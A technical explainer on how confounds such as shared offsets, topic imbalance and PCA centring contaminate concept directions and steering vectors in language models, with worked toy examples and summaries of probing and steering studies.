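# Removing Confounds from Concept Directions: Mean-Centring, Projection and Random-Vector Baselines

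## Concept directions and what can contaminate them

A concept direction is a vector that represents a concept, such as truth, fear or refusal, inside a language model. Researchers find it by running the model on examples with and without the concept and comparing the model's internal activations. Without retraining the model, they can then use the direction to detect the concept in new text, or add it to the activations to change what the model writes.

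The comparison picks up every difference between the two sets of examples, and the concept is rarely the only one. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about chemistry, part of the resulting direction will separate geography from chemistry. Mean-centring, projection and random-vector baselines are ways to find or remove different kinds of contamination.

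### From activations to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for that token, called the residual stream. At a given layer, this vector is the token's input embedding (the list of numbers with which the token enters the model) plus the outputs of all the attention and feed-forward blocks so far (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Here, "activation" means this vector at one layer and one token position. In the models Sadeghi and Becker study, an activation has several thousand entries.

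The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is the difference-in-means:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

Marks and Tegmark introduced the difference-in-means method for finding a truth direction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), where they called it mass-mean probing. According to *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), it had by then become the most widely used way to compute a steering vector.

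The other common method is to train a linear classifier, or probe. Logistic regression learns a weight vector w and a constant b such that w·h + b, mapped to the range from 0 to 1, is near 1 for activations h with the concept and near 0 for the others. The vector w serves as the concept direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, compares directions from both methods.

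The recipes can disagree because they treat spread differently. The difference-in-means joins the two class averages and ignores how widely the examples scatter around them. A classifier has to account for that scatter, because a gap between the averages is a poor guide to the class of a single example when each class varies a lot along the same axis. The Fisher discriminant, a close relative of logistic regression, does so explicitly. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance of the activations, so axes with a wide spread count for less. A probe may even put weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept, if that coordinate shares noise with an informative one and subtracting it reduces the noise in the score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*,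 therefore favour the difference-in-means when they want the direction along which activations change with the concept. They add that the change has to follow a fixed direction and that the data have to hold other factors constant, which is the condition that causes most of the trouble.

### Reading, comparing and intervening

To read a concept from a new activation h, a researcher takes the dot product h·v, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A high score means that h has a large component along v. AUROC measures how well the scores sort the examples. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change it.

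Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Intervening means editing activations while the model runs. With v scaled to length 1, steering adds a multiple of it,

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and ablation removes the component along it,

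h′ = h − (h·v)v

so that the edited activation scores exactly zero on v. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both formulas to a refusal direction, the one to induce refusals and the other to suppress them.

### An additive model and toy data

A simple model is enough to show how contamination gets in. Suppose that every activation is a sum:

activation = shared offset + concept part + confound part + noise

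The offset is the same for every example. The concept part depends on the label, the confound part depends on some other property such as topic or format, and the noise is whatever remains.

For worked numbers, take three vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other: e1 for the concept, e2 for the topic and e3 for the offset. Each activation is

h = 10 e3 + y e1 + 2t e2 + noise

Here y is +1 for examples with the concept and −1 for examples without it, and t is +1 for one topic and −1 for the other. The classes are equally large and the noise averages out, but t = +1 in 80% of the positive examples and only 20% of the negative ones.

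The difference-in-means vector for these data is 2 e1 + 2.4 e2, so its cosine with the concept axis is 2/√(2² + 2.4²), or 0.64. Its topic component is larger than its concept component, even though the labels don't mark topic.

Ignoring noise, the contaminated direction still has an AUROC of 0.96 on fresh data of the same kind. It gives each example a score of 2y + 4.8t, so it misranks a pair only when both examples are minority cases, with the positive example at t = −1 (scoring −2.8) and the negative example at t = +1 (scoring 2.8). Its AUROC drops to 0.75 on test data where both topics are equally common in both classes. A direction along e2 alone, which contains nothing of the concept, would reach 0.80 on the lopsided data (counting ties as half).

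A classifier can do better. If the noise has variance 1 along every axis, the Fisher discriminant for these data has a cosine of 0.95 with the concept axis, because the topic varies a good deal within each class and the discriminant gives less weight to directions with high within-class variance. That variation comes from the minority cases, where t differs from y. If t always equalled y, the topic would not vary within a class, and the cosine would fall to 0.45.

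Real activations may not decompose into a simple sum. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) decomposes the activations for a task with three inputs, A, B and C, into a shared mean, a term for each input, and terms for their interactions. In the steering vector for the difference B − A, the single-input terms average to zero, leaving only the interaction terms, which the simple sum omits. Difference-in-means steering still corresponds to that vector. But if a concept can interact with a confound in the same way, its direction may change from one topic to the next, and then no single subtraction will remove the confound.

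### Four sources of artifact

The shared offset mostly harms comparisons between raw vectors. In the toy data, two examples that disagree on both concept and topic still have a cosine of 0.90, because the offset, 10 e3, is much larger than everything else. A difference-in-means cancels any offset that both classes share, but a concept vector built from the mean of one class alone keeps it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in the output layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, where each vocabulary token has its own vector. A single token's vector points mostly in a direction shared by all tokens, so the paper uses differences between groups of tokens. Mean-centring is the general remedy for an offset.

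Centring does little to correct an unequal mixture, the flaw built into the toy data. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) introduced this flaw into real data. They took ten AxBench concepts, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and compared a dataset with natural topic proportions against an equally large one that drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They used a form of centring, measuring each steering vector from the average of all class means. With the skewed data, the vector still had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used topic labels to remove the topic component, the score rose to 0.583. Balancing the clusters, either in the sampling or in the way the means are computed, is a more direct safeguard.

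Balancing is not always possible, because a concept may be correlated with another property in nearly all existing examples. For instance, most tests of language models look like tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a probe meant to detect a model's awareness of being evaluated flagged 94.5% of ordinary user requests when they were put in benchmark format. One quick check for such confounds is to see how well a classifier does without activations. On AxBench, a classifier that only counts words has an average AUROC of 0.914, against 0.942 for difference-in-means. *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a 2026 paper on instruction hierarchy, reports a probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only known facts about each prompt, such as the type of constraint and the direction of the conflict, reaches 0.80. The probe therefore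 adds 17 points over that classifier, compared with 47 over chance. When balancing can't separate the concept from the correlated property, the appropriate safeguard is to project that property out and then test what the remainder still predicts.

Chance and selection can produce a result without any confound. Two unrelated directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, which is 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Chance affects fitted directions more. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate any labelling of the examples, including a random one, so only its performance on held-out examples is informative. Selection can inflate even held-out scores, because a researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one is taking the maximum of many noisy numbers. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*,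 re-examined published evaluation-awareness scores that were maxima of this kind. He built directions to carry no information about evaluation, and their scores reached 70% to 116% of the published ones.

Random baselines guard against this by showing what a procedure yields when there is no concept to find. But they would not reveal the topic confound in the toy data. If we added a few thousand dimensions of noise to that data, random directions would score close to 0.5, and the contaminated direction, at 0.96, would far outscore them.

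### Three claims that need different evidence

The weakest claim about a concept direction is that something in the activations predicts the label. A held-out AUROC above a suitable random baseline supports this claim. In the toy data, the predictive information could be the topic alone.

Specificity is the stronger claim that the direction tracks the concept rather than features that usually occur with it. Showing this requires examples in which the concept and those features occur without each other, such as positive examples on the same topic as the negative ones, or a test of what remains after the confound is removed.

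A third claim is that the model's output depends on the information. Testing this requires an intervention, because even a high reading score does not show that the model uses what it represents. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model that represents the applicant's gender without basing its decision on it.

Galeone and colleagues found that a direction can detect a distinction well without being the one the model uses to act on it. They asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, such as the capital of a country that does not exist. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000. But when they steered with the difference-in-means, the model refused less often and fabricated more. A second detection direction, which they read off the output vocabulary, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction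 that produces refusals, which is about six times the chance level but far from alignment. The two detection directions had a cosine of just 0.11 with each other, though both separated the questions almost perfectly, so good detection does not identify a unique direction. They also studied the model's habit of wrapping JSON output in code fences, and there they found one vector that both separated fenced from clean output and, when added, stopped the fencing on every query. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

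Larger comparisons show the same pattern. Averaged over AxBench, the difference-in-means and the linear probe detect concepts about equally well (0.942 and 0.940), but their steering scores are 0.239 and 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions running from a Fisher-like discriminant to the difference-in-means in three models, holding the side effect on unrelated text fixed. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference-in-means. For truthfulness, the best probes had only 21% to 64% of the difference-in-means' steering effect, but for sentiment the best probe steered about as well as the difference-in-means.

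Successful steering is also incomplete evidence. A push along 2 e1 + 2.4 e2 moves an activation further in topic than in concept, so either could cause the change in the output. Some outputs also change under almost any push. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models toward "unknown", the share of uncertain wrong answers that turned into abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

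## Subtracting the mean that all activations share

Every activation in the toy data contains the vector 10 e3, which carries no information about the concept or the topic. Averaging doesn't remove it, so the positive examples have the mean e1 + 1.2 e2 + 10 e3 and the negative examples have the mean −e1 − 1.2 e2 + 10 e3. These means are opposite except for the shared offset, yet their cosine is 97.56/102.44, or 0.952. Subtracting their midpoint, 10 e3, leaves e1 + 1.2 e2 and its opposite, which have a cosine of −1.

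Language models have the same property, called anisotropy. Their activations sit off to one side of the origin (the zero vector) instead of spreading evenly around it. A cosine measures the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, so if the activations are all far away on one side, any two of them seem to point the same way. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even when they are far apart.

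Mean-centring moves the origin to a reference mean m that the researcher chooses. The researcher either replaces each activation h with h − m or subtracts m from a concept vector.

### How large the offset is

Brzozowski and Chung measured the effect in layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They clustered neighbouring activations and compared the cluster means. The average cosine between two cluster means was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. In DinoV2, a vision model, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001. They were checking a claim that a certain kind of sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many candidate features, learns the same features in every training run. Without centring, any method whose features stay close to the data mean will look reproducible by cosine similarity, regardless of what it has learned.

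The offset varies between models and layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures it using the average activation of each vocabulary token. The offset is the distance from the origin to the centre of these averages, and the spread is the distance from that centre to a typical average. In GPT-2, the offset grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The ratio of spread to offset is about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and 0.3 at the last layer. In Gemma-2, this ratio starts above 1 and settles at 0.6 to 0.7.

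These ratios translate roughly into cosines. If two vectors differ from the centre in unrelated directions, each by r times the centre's distance from the origin, their cosine is 1/(1 + r²). Vectors that share only the offset therefore have a cosine of 0.61 when r = 0.8 and 0.92 when r = 0.3.

Direct measurements fall in the same range. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) measured cosines in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. The average was 0.75 between random text activations, 0.74 between random image activations, and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation. *The False Resonance* (2026) found that random pairs of recordings scored between 0.92 and 0.98 in emotion2vec, a model that turns recorded speech into vectors meant to capture emotion. Such high scores leave very little room for a real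 match to stand out. Raw concept vectors have the same problem. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found no negative cosine between opposite emotions in any model it tested.

### Steering with a single set of examples

A difference-in-means needs a second set of examples, and for some behaviours it is hard to choose one. Fantasy stories, for example, have no obvious opposite. The mean of the fantasy stories alone contains the offset that all activations share. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of that offset in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). They took the idea from earlier work on word vectors, in which researchers subtracted the mean and then also removed the strongest remaining directions.

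They model the activation of example i in the target dataset as

xᵢ = αᵢ f + b + vᵢ

where f is the direction for the behaviour, αᵢ is its strength in that example, b is an offset common to all the model's activations, and vᵢ is everything particular to the example. If the vᵢ average out to zero, the mean over many examples approaches αf + b, where α is now the average strength. A second mean, taken over a sample of ordinary training text, approximates b. The method then has four steps:

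1. Run the model on the target dataset and average the activations at one layer, across all token positions.
2. Do the same for the sample of training text.
3. Subtract the second mean from the first.
4. Add a multiple of the result to the activation at the final token position while the model generates text.

In the toy data, the raw mean of the positive class has a length of 10.12, nearly all of it from the offset. Adding this vector, scaled to length 1, moves an activation by 0.10 along the concept axis, 0.12 along the topic axis and 0.99 along the offset. After centring, a vector of the same length moves it by 0.64 along the concept axis and 0.77 along the topic axis. A larger multiple of the raw vector would produce the same movement along the concept axis, but it would also move the activation far along the offset.

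Jorgensen and colleagues first looked at which vocabulary tokens their vectors favoured. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 short stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sports) and extracted vectors at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five tokens, among them "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "magical", the science fiction list "interstellar", and the sports list "victorious".

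They then tried to make GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments less toxically, using affectionate texts, again written by GPT-3.5, as the target dataset. The centred vector gave less toxic and more positive continuations than every other method they tested, including an existing one that subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". That method uses only one pair of prompts, so the centred vector's advantage over it could come partly from having more data. The raw mean of the same affectionate texts is a better test of centring, and it also did worse than the centred vector. In a further experiment, steering a story toward another genre increased the words typical of that genre and reduced those of the original one. They compared these stories only with unsteered text, so the result shows that centred vectors work but not how much the centring contributes.

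The clearest numerical evidence that subtracting the mean helps comes from function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. A simple way to build one is to average the activations from prompts that demonstrate the task. Across six tasks at layer 15 of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, vectors built this way gave 29.2% accuracy, and subtracting the mean activation on training text raised it to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, country to capital and English to French, with small improvements on the other four.

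Centring helped in most layers of GPT-J, but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where anisotropy is strongest, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where the gains occurred. They also found much weaker anisotropy in the Llama-2 models than in GPT-J, so a large gain in one model does not reliably predict a large gain in another.

Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the comparison on GPT-J in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, choosing the best layer and steering strength separately for each method. The raw vectors were also tested at their best strength, so a badly chosen multiplier can't explain the gains from mean-centring in additive steering. They also tested conceptors, which replace the added vector with a matrix that pulls activations toward the region the task examples occupy.

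| Task | Added vector, raw | Added vector, centred | Conceptor, raw | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.54% | 31.20% | 52.14% | 52.82% |
| Capitalise | 93.16% | 95.00% | 96.68% | 96.26% |
| Country to capital | 32.04% | 63.90% | 81.62% | 85.32% |
| English to French | 18.88% | 34.32% | 59.02% | 61.32% |
| Present to past | 69.66% | 83.32% | 91.56% | 91.88% |

Centring nearly doubled the accuracy of the added vector on two tasks. It had little effect on conceptors and made them slightly worse on one task. A conceptor without centring outperformed a centred vector on every task, so the shared mean was only part of what limited the added vector.

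### What centring changes and what it leaves alone

As the previous section noted, a difference-in-means already cancels the offset. With class means μ₁ and μ₀,

(μ₁ − m) − (μ₀ − m) = μ₁ − μ₀

for any m. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that earlier methods based on pairs of opposites were already centring implicitly for this reason. The cancellation depends on subtracting the same m everywhere and doing nothing else. Some researchers also rescale each activation to length 1 before they centre, and that step does change the difference-in-means.

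We therefore need to centre mean activations before comparing them, but not differences between mean activations. Suppose we want to know whether a model represents happiness similarly in pictures and in sentences. The mean activations for happy pictures and for happy sentences both contain the offset, so their raw cosine will be high even if the model represents happiness differently in the two. The happy-minus-sad vectors from pictures and from sentences do not contain the offset, so we can compare them directly.

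Centring the activations has no effect on the AUROC of a fixed direction v. The new score is

(h − m)·v = h·v − m·v

and m·v is the same for every example, so only the threshold moves. A probe with a fitted constant absorbs the shift in that constant. A threshold copied from uncentred data will be wrong, though, and a rule such as "count every positive score as a detection" can change its verdict on every example. Scoring by cosine instead of dot product is also sensitive to centring, because each score is divided by the length of its own activation, and centring changes those lengths by different amounts.

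If v is the mean of a single class, centring v itself by subtracting m gives a different direction and can change the AUROC a lot. In the toy data with noise of variance 1 along every axis, the raw positive mean e1 + 1.2 e2 + 10 e3 has an AUROC of only 0.63, because most of its weight is on e3, where the examples differ only by noise. The centred version, e1 + 1.2 e2, has an AUROC of 0.90.

That 0.90 still owes much to topic, because the centred vector is half the difference-in-means from the previous section and contains the same confound.

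### Choosing the reference mean

The formula for centring leaves m open, and the choice of m decides what the resulting vector contrasts the concept with.

With two classes, the natural reference is their midpoint. Subtracting it from μ₁ gives (μ₁ − μ₀)/2, which is half the difference-in-means vector. With K concepts, a common choice is the average of the K concept means, which Xenos and colleagues use. Subtracting this average from one concept's mean gives (K − 1)/K times the difference between that mean and the average of the other means, so the direction is the same as when contrasting the concept with the rest. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses this contrast to make a model write in a chosen language, subtracting the mean of the other languages in the study from that language's mean.

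The third option is to subtract the mean of a general corpus, which removes less. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over 200 short web texts from the data used to train GPT-2, and Postmus and Abreu followed the same procedure. Anything that the target examples share but ordinary web text lacks will remain in the vector. All the fantasy stories were at most ten lines long and written by GPT-3.5, so the fantasy vector probably represents those traits as well as fantasy. In Postmus and Abreu's function-vector experiments, every activation came from the colon at the end of a list of examples, so subtracting a web-text mean would not remove features typical of such lists. Subtracting an average over all the genres, or all the tasks, would remove most of these shared features.

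But an average over similar concepts can also take out part of the concept. Suppose the mean activation for Spanish is the offset plus a part s that belongs to Spanish alone and a part r that all Romance languages share. French and Italian also contain r, along with parts of their own, while Chinese and Korean contain only the offset and their own parts. If all these parts have length 1 and are at right angles, then:

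- centring Spanish on the mean of French and Italian gives s − (f + i)/2, with no trace of r;
- centring it on the mean of Chinese and Korean gives s + r − (c + k)/2.

Both are reasonable "Spanish vectors", and their cosine is 0.52. The first is better for telling Spanish from Italian, while the second contains more of what distinguishes Spanish from Korean. A vector built one way may fail a test designed for the other, so a report of a concept vector should state its reference set.

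Changing the reference adds the same vector to every concept vector in a study, which changes all their cosines and makes them hard to compare across studies. *The False Resonance*, for example, centres its speech vectors on the mean of whichever dataset it is evaluating, so the same two recordings could get different similarity scores in different datasets.

An improvement after centring can also be misleading. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) tested whether demographic groups with similar survey answers, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, also have similar internal representations in Mistral-7B. When several types of group were pooled, centring raised the correlation between the two kinds of similarity from 0.185 to 0.301. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three types measured, such as combinations of age and party. The pooled gain came from differences in scale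 between the types, so Robbani rejected centring for the whole study. The mean of a mixed set can also lie closer to the cluster with the most examples, which calls for balancing the clusters or centring within each one.

### Centred vectors must point away from each other

Once K vectors have been centred on their own average, they sum to zero, which restricts the angles between them. The squared length of the sum is also zero, and it equals the sum of all the squared lengths plus the sum of the dot products over all ordered pairs. If every centred vector has length r and the average pairwise cosine is c, this reads

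K r² + K(K − 1) r² c = 0

so c = −1/(K − 1). Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives this proof and points out that it holds for any set of vectors, whether or not a model has learned anything.

The cosine of −1 at the start of this section is the case K = 2. Two class means centred on their midpoint are always exact opposites, even if the classes are unrelated. With K = 3 and equal lengths, every pair has a cosine of −1/2, which is an angle of 120 degrees. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) compares posts of three different ages on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The three average text embeddings, measured from a shared mean, should lie about 120 degrees apart by construction, so only a departure from that baseline could be a finding.

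The artifact is easy to mistake for a discovery. In an earlier version of his paper, Abrahao sorted tokens into ten categories and found an average cosine of about −0.10 between the centred category means. Theories of how classifiers learn predict that class means will spread out as evenly as possible, which for ten classes means a cosine of −0.111 for every pair. He took the match as evidence that language models spread out their category means in the same way. But random groupings of the same tokens matched the prediction as well or better, and he withdrew that version before review.

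If the vectors have unequal lengths, their average cosine can differ from −1/(K − 1), although their average dot product must still be negative. When the reference is a weighted mean, the weighted vectors sum to zero instead. The average cosine of a centred set is therefore almost uninformative, and among ten concepts, a cosine of about −0.1 would be expected between two unrelated ones. The spread of the cosines can be informative, since some pairs may be much closer or much further apart than the average. Abrahao recommends comparing that spread with the spread produced by arbitrary groupings of the same data.

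The same arithmetic applies to the figures from Pythia-160m. For a large number of centroids, −1/(K − 1) is close to zero, so any arrangement with similar lengths would give an average cosine close to the 0.002 found after centring. That value is consistent with centroids spread evenly in all directions, as Brzozowski and Chung describe it, but also with centroids bunched into a few tight groups. The average of 0.362 before centring is informative because it reflects the size of the offset.

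### When PCA subtracts the concept

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. Some steering tools apply it to the differences between paired activations, one with the concept and one without, and use the first axis as the concept direction. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its input, which here is the difference-in-means.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a July 2026 blog post about an open-source library for building steering vectors, describes a case in which this deletes the concept completely. A user who wants an "oceans" vector might pair one fixed prompt, "Tell me about oceans.", with a list of prompts about other words. Each difference is dᵢ = p − nᵢ, where p is the activation for the oceans prompt and nᵢ is the activation for the other prompt. With n̄ as the mean of the nᵢ, the mean difference is p − n̄, and after PCA subtracts it, each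 pair becomes

dᵢ − (p − n̄) = −(nᵢ − n̄)

PCA now returns the main axis of variation among the other words, whatever the fixed prompt is about, so the oceans prompt no longer affects the result. The measurements in the post agree with the algebra. At every layer, the extracted direction had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the other words alone. Directions extracted from two halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.4 with each other, compared with about 0.98 for the difference-in-means.

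On the toy data, PCA would return e2, a pure topic direction mislabelled as the concept. When one positive example is held fixed and the negative examples vary, with noise of variance 1 along every axis, the negatives have variance 3.56 along the topic axis and 1 along every other axis, and PCA returns the direction of greatest variance.

The post limits its claim to a fixed positive prompt. When both sides vary, centring can leave part of the concept, but only if its strength differs between pairs. If pair i differs by aᵢ times the concept direction, centring leaves (aᵢ − ā) times that direction, where ā is the average of the aᵢ, so a concept that shifts every pair by the same amount is still removed. The simplest remedy is to use the difference-in-means. To use PCA instead, one can skip its centring step, or first flip the sign of a random half of the differences so that their mean is close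 to zero and a strong concept becomes the largest source of variation.

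## When the two classes mix topics or formats unequally

Centring does not remove the topic confound in the toy data. The confound arises because 80% of the positive examples have the topic t = +1, compared with 20% of the negative ones.

To calculate the contamination, sort the examples into clusters, such as topics or prompt formats. Suppose that all examples in cluster k share a vector mₖ, and that the concept adds the same vector c in every cluster. If cluster k supplies a share pₖ of the positive examples and a share qₖ of the negative ones, the class means are

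μ₁ = c + Σ pₖmₖ

μ₀ = Σ qₖmₖ

and the difference-in-means is

μ₁ − μ₀ = c + Σ (pₖ − qₖ) mₖ

The sum on the right is the bias, which is zero if every cluster has the same share in both classes. With two clusters, A and B, it reduces to (p_A − q_A)(m_A − m_B). In the toy data, the shares differ by 0.6 and the topic means by 4 e2, so the bias is 2.4 e2. Adding the concept effect, 2 e1, gives the contaminated direction 2 e1 + 2.4 e2.

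Balancing the topics more evenly reduces the bias, but collecting more data with the same mix does not. With a 60/40 split, the bias would be 0.8 e2, and the direction's cosine with the concept axis would be 0.93 instead of 0.64. Even a small imbalance can outweigh the concept effect when the topic clusters lie far apart. If the topics differed by 40 e2, a 55/45 split would add 4 e2, twice the concept effect. Imbalances of that size arise by chance when a researcher draws 50 examples per class at random from two equally common topics, because the difference in shares between the classes has a standard deviation of 0.1.

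The formula uses shares within each class, so having many more negatives than positives does not by itself introduce bias. However, extreme class imbalance can distort how probe scores appear to change with model size.

### Comparing examples within a cluster

Researchers who write their own examples can use matched pairs. Each positive example gets a negative partner from the same cluster, and subtracting one from the other cancels mₖ. Any other difference within the pairs remains in the result. For example, if every negative example is a true statement with "not" inserted, the direction will contain "not" as well as falsehood.

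A crossed design puts every topic and format into both classes in the same proportions, so that every pₖ equals qₖ. This requires the researcher to control the label. If the label depends on what the model does, such as whether it solves a problem, a balanced set of prompts can still produce unbalanced classes.

With existing data, one can give every cell equal weight, where a cell is one combination of cluster and class. This means taking the difference-in-means inside each of the K clusters and averaging the results:

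v = (1/K) Σ (μ₁ₖ − μ₀ₖ)

In the toy data, the difference for the topic t = +1 is (e1 + 2 e2 + 10 e3) − (−e1 + 2 e2 + 10 e3), or 2 e1. The other topic also gives 2 e1, so the average is exactly 2 e1. With noise, however, v varies more than the plain difference-in-means. With 100 examples per class and noise of variance 1, its error has a variance of 0.031 along each axis, compared with 0.020, because two of the four cell means are computed from only 20 examples each. The weights can be unequal, as long as both classes use the same ones.

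The last option is to subtract each cluster's own mean and then pool the data. This also removes the topic, along with part of the concept. The topic t = +1 has 80% positive examples, so its mean contains 0.6 e1, and centring leaves its positives at 0.4 e1 and its negatives at −1.6 e1. In the other topic they end up at 1.6 e1 and −0.4 e1. The pooled difference-in-means is then 1.28 e1, which has the right direction but is too short. The length doesn't matter if the researcher rescales the direction to length 1, but equally positive examples still get different centred scores in different topics. Centring each cluster on the midpoint of its two class means avoids this problem but requires labels.

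For a confound that is a number, such as prompt length, regression can take the place of clusters.

### Clusters with only one class

After centring, cluster k's weight in the pooled difference is proportional to nₖπₖ(1 − πₖ), where nₖ is its number of examples and πₖ is the share of them that are positive. A cluster with only one class has zero weight. Without examples of the other class, we can't estimate how the concept changes activations within that cluster.

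Clusters that contain only one class can make up most of a dataset. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program's correctness can be detected from a model's activations. It used diffusion language models, which write code by repeatedly filling in partly masked text. Passing programs come mostly from easy problems, so a plain difference-in-means between passing and failing programs could just measure difficulty. The paper therefore treated each problem as a cluster and used only problems with both passing and failing attempts. For DiffuCoder-7B, which made five attempts at each problem, only 19 of 120 problems were usable, leaving 95 of 600 attempts.

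They centred the activations within each problem and fitted the direction in five rounds, keeping all attempts at a problem together in either the training or the test data. Otherwise, a probe could learn to recognise a problem that the model usually solves. They then calculated the AUROC for each problem separately and averaged the results, so ranking attempts at easy problems above attempts at hard ones could not raise the score.

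The direction had an AUROC of 0.842. Difficulty can't explain this figure, but a confidence score based on how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens did almost as well, at 0.838. With 19 problems, that difference means little. The 0.842 also comes from the best of many layers, which was selected using the same scores used to calculate that figure. On Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional model that writes from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 and the confidence score had 0.703.

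Comparing programs within the same problem leaves other confounds in place, since failing programs may also differ in other ways, such as length. Miglani and colleagues checked this with small edits that can break a program without changing its style, such as replacing < with <=. DiffuCoder's activations still separated the passing from the failing versions, with AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks. But steering along the direction did not help the model write correct code. The model solved 14 of 30 problems when steered toward "pass", 15 without steering, and 5 when steered toward "fail".

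Dropping the one-class clusters also limits the result to the 19 problems that DiffuCoder solves some of the time. It may not hold for problems the model always or never solves. The same difficulty arises in studies of patients in hospitals and students in schools. Ben-Michael, Feller and Keele (2026) point out in *A Weighting Framework for Clusters as Confounders in Observational Studies* that removing hospitals where every patient received the same treatment yields an estimate for a different population, which may not be well defined. One alternative is to compare examples across clusters that have similar summary statistics. This keeps the one-class clusters but assumes that the statistics capture everything relevant about a cluster.

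A dataset can be balanced globally, across all prompts, or locally, within each cluster, such as a topic. Suppose positive prompts are longer than negative ones in science and shorter in history, so that the average lengths match overall. This global balance is enough if length affects activations in the same way in both topics. Otherwise, the difference-in-means will still contain an effect of length.

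Researchers can sometimes create the missing combinations of class and format, as Devbunova did by putting ordinary user requests in benchmark format. Without such examples, no statistical adjustment could separate testing from format.

### Centring new examples

A direction fitted on centred data is often used to score examples from clusters outside the training set. Centring those examples on their own cluster means lets information pass between test examples.

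Suppose the toy test data come in pairs from the same cluster, one positive and one negative. Along e1, with noise of variance 1, uncentred scores have an AUROC of 0.921. Subtracting each pair's mean raises it to 0.977, although the direction is the same. The improvement occurs because each score is now relative to a partner known to be of the opposite class, which halves the noise variance. A monitor that scores one example at a time can't use this method because it has no such partner.

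The opposite failure occurs when a test cluster contains only positives. Centring sets their average score to zero, so a threshold at zero will miss about half of them. The cluster means should therefore come from training data, or from reference examples that would also be available in deployment. This leak does not affect the within-problem AUROC of Miglani and colleagues, because centring shifts the scores of all attempts at a problem by the same amount.

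### What metadata alone can predict

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the classes were unbalanced despite a crossed design. Models received contradictory system and user instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and one to answer in plain prose. The study used 41 such conflicts in both directions, with five wordings of each instruction. Each example was labelled by which instruction the model followed. Models obeyed the system much more often in some conflicts than in others, and the metadata-only classifier mentioned earlier can use these differences to predict the label. The table compares its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) with that of three directions fitted to activations.

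| Model | Metadata only | Difference-in-means | Logistic regression | Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The difference-in-means looks informative in all three models when compared with chance, but it beats the metadata baseline by only one point in Llama and does not improve on it in the other two. Ignoring noise, the toy direction also does no better than a classifier that uses only the topic. Its score 2y + 4.8t always has the sign of t, so with a threshold halfway between the class means, both are right 80% of the time.

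Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this, because it breaks every link with the outcome, including the link between metadata and outcome. With shuffled labels, accuracy on Llama fell to between 0.494 and 0.498.

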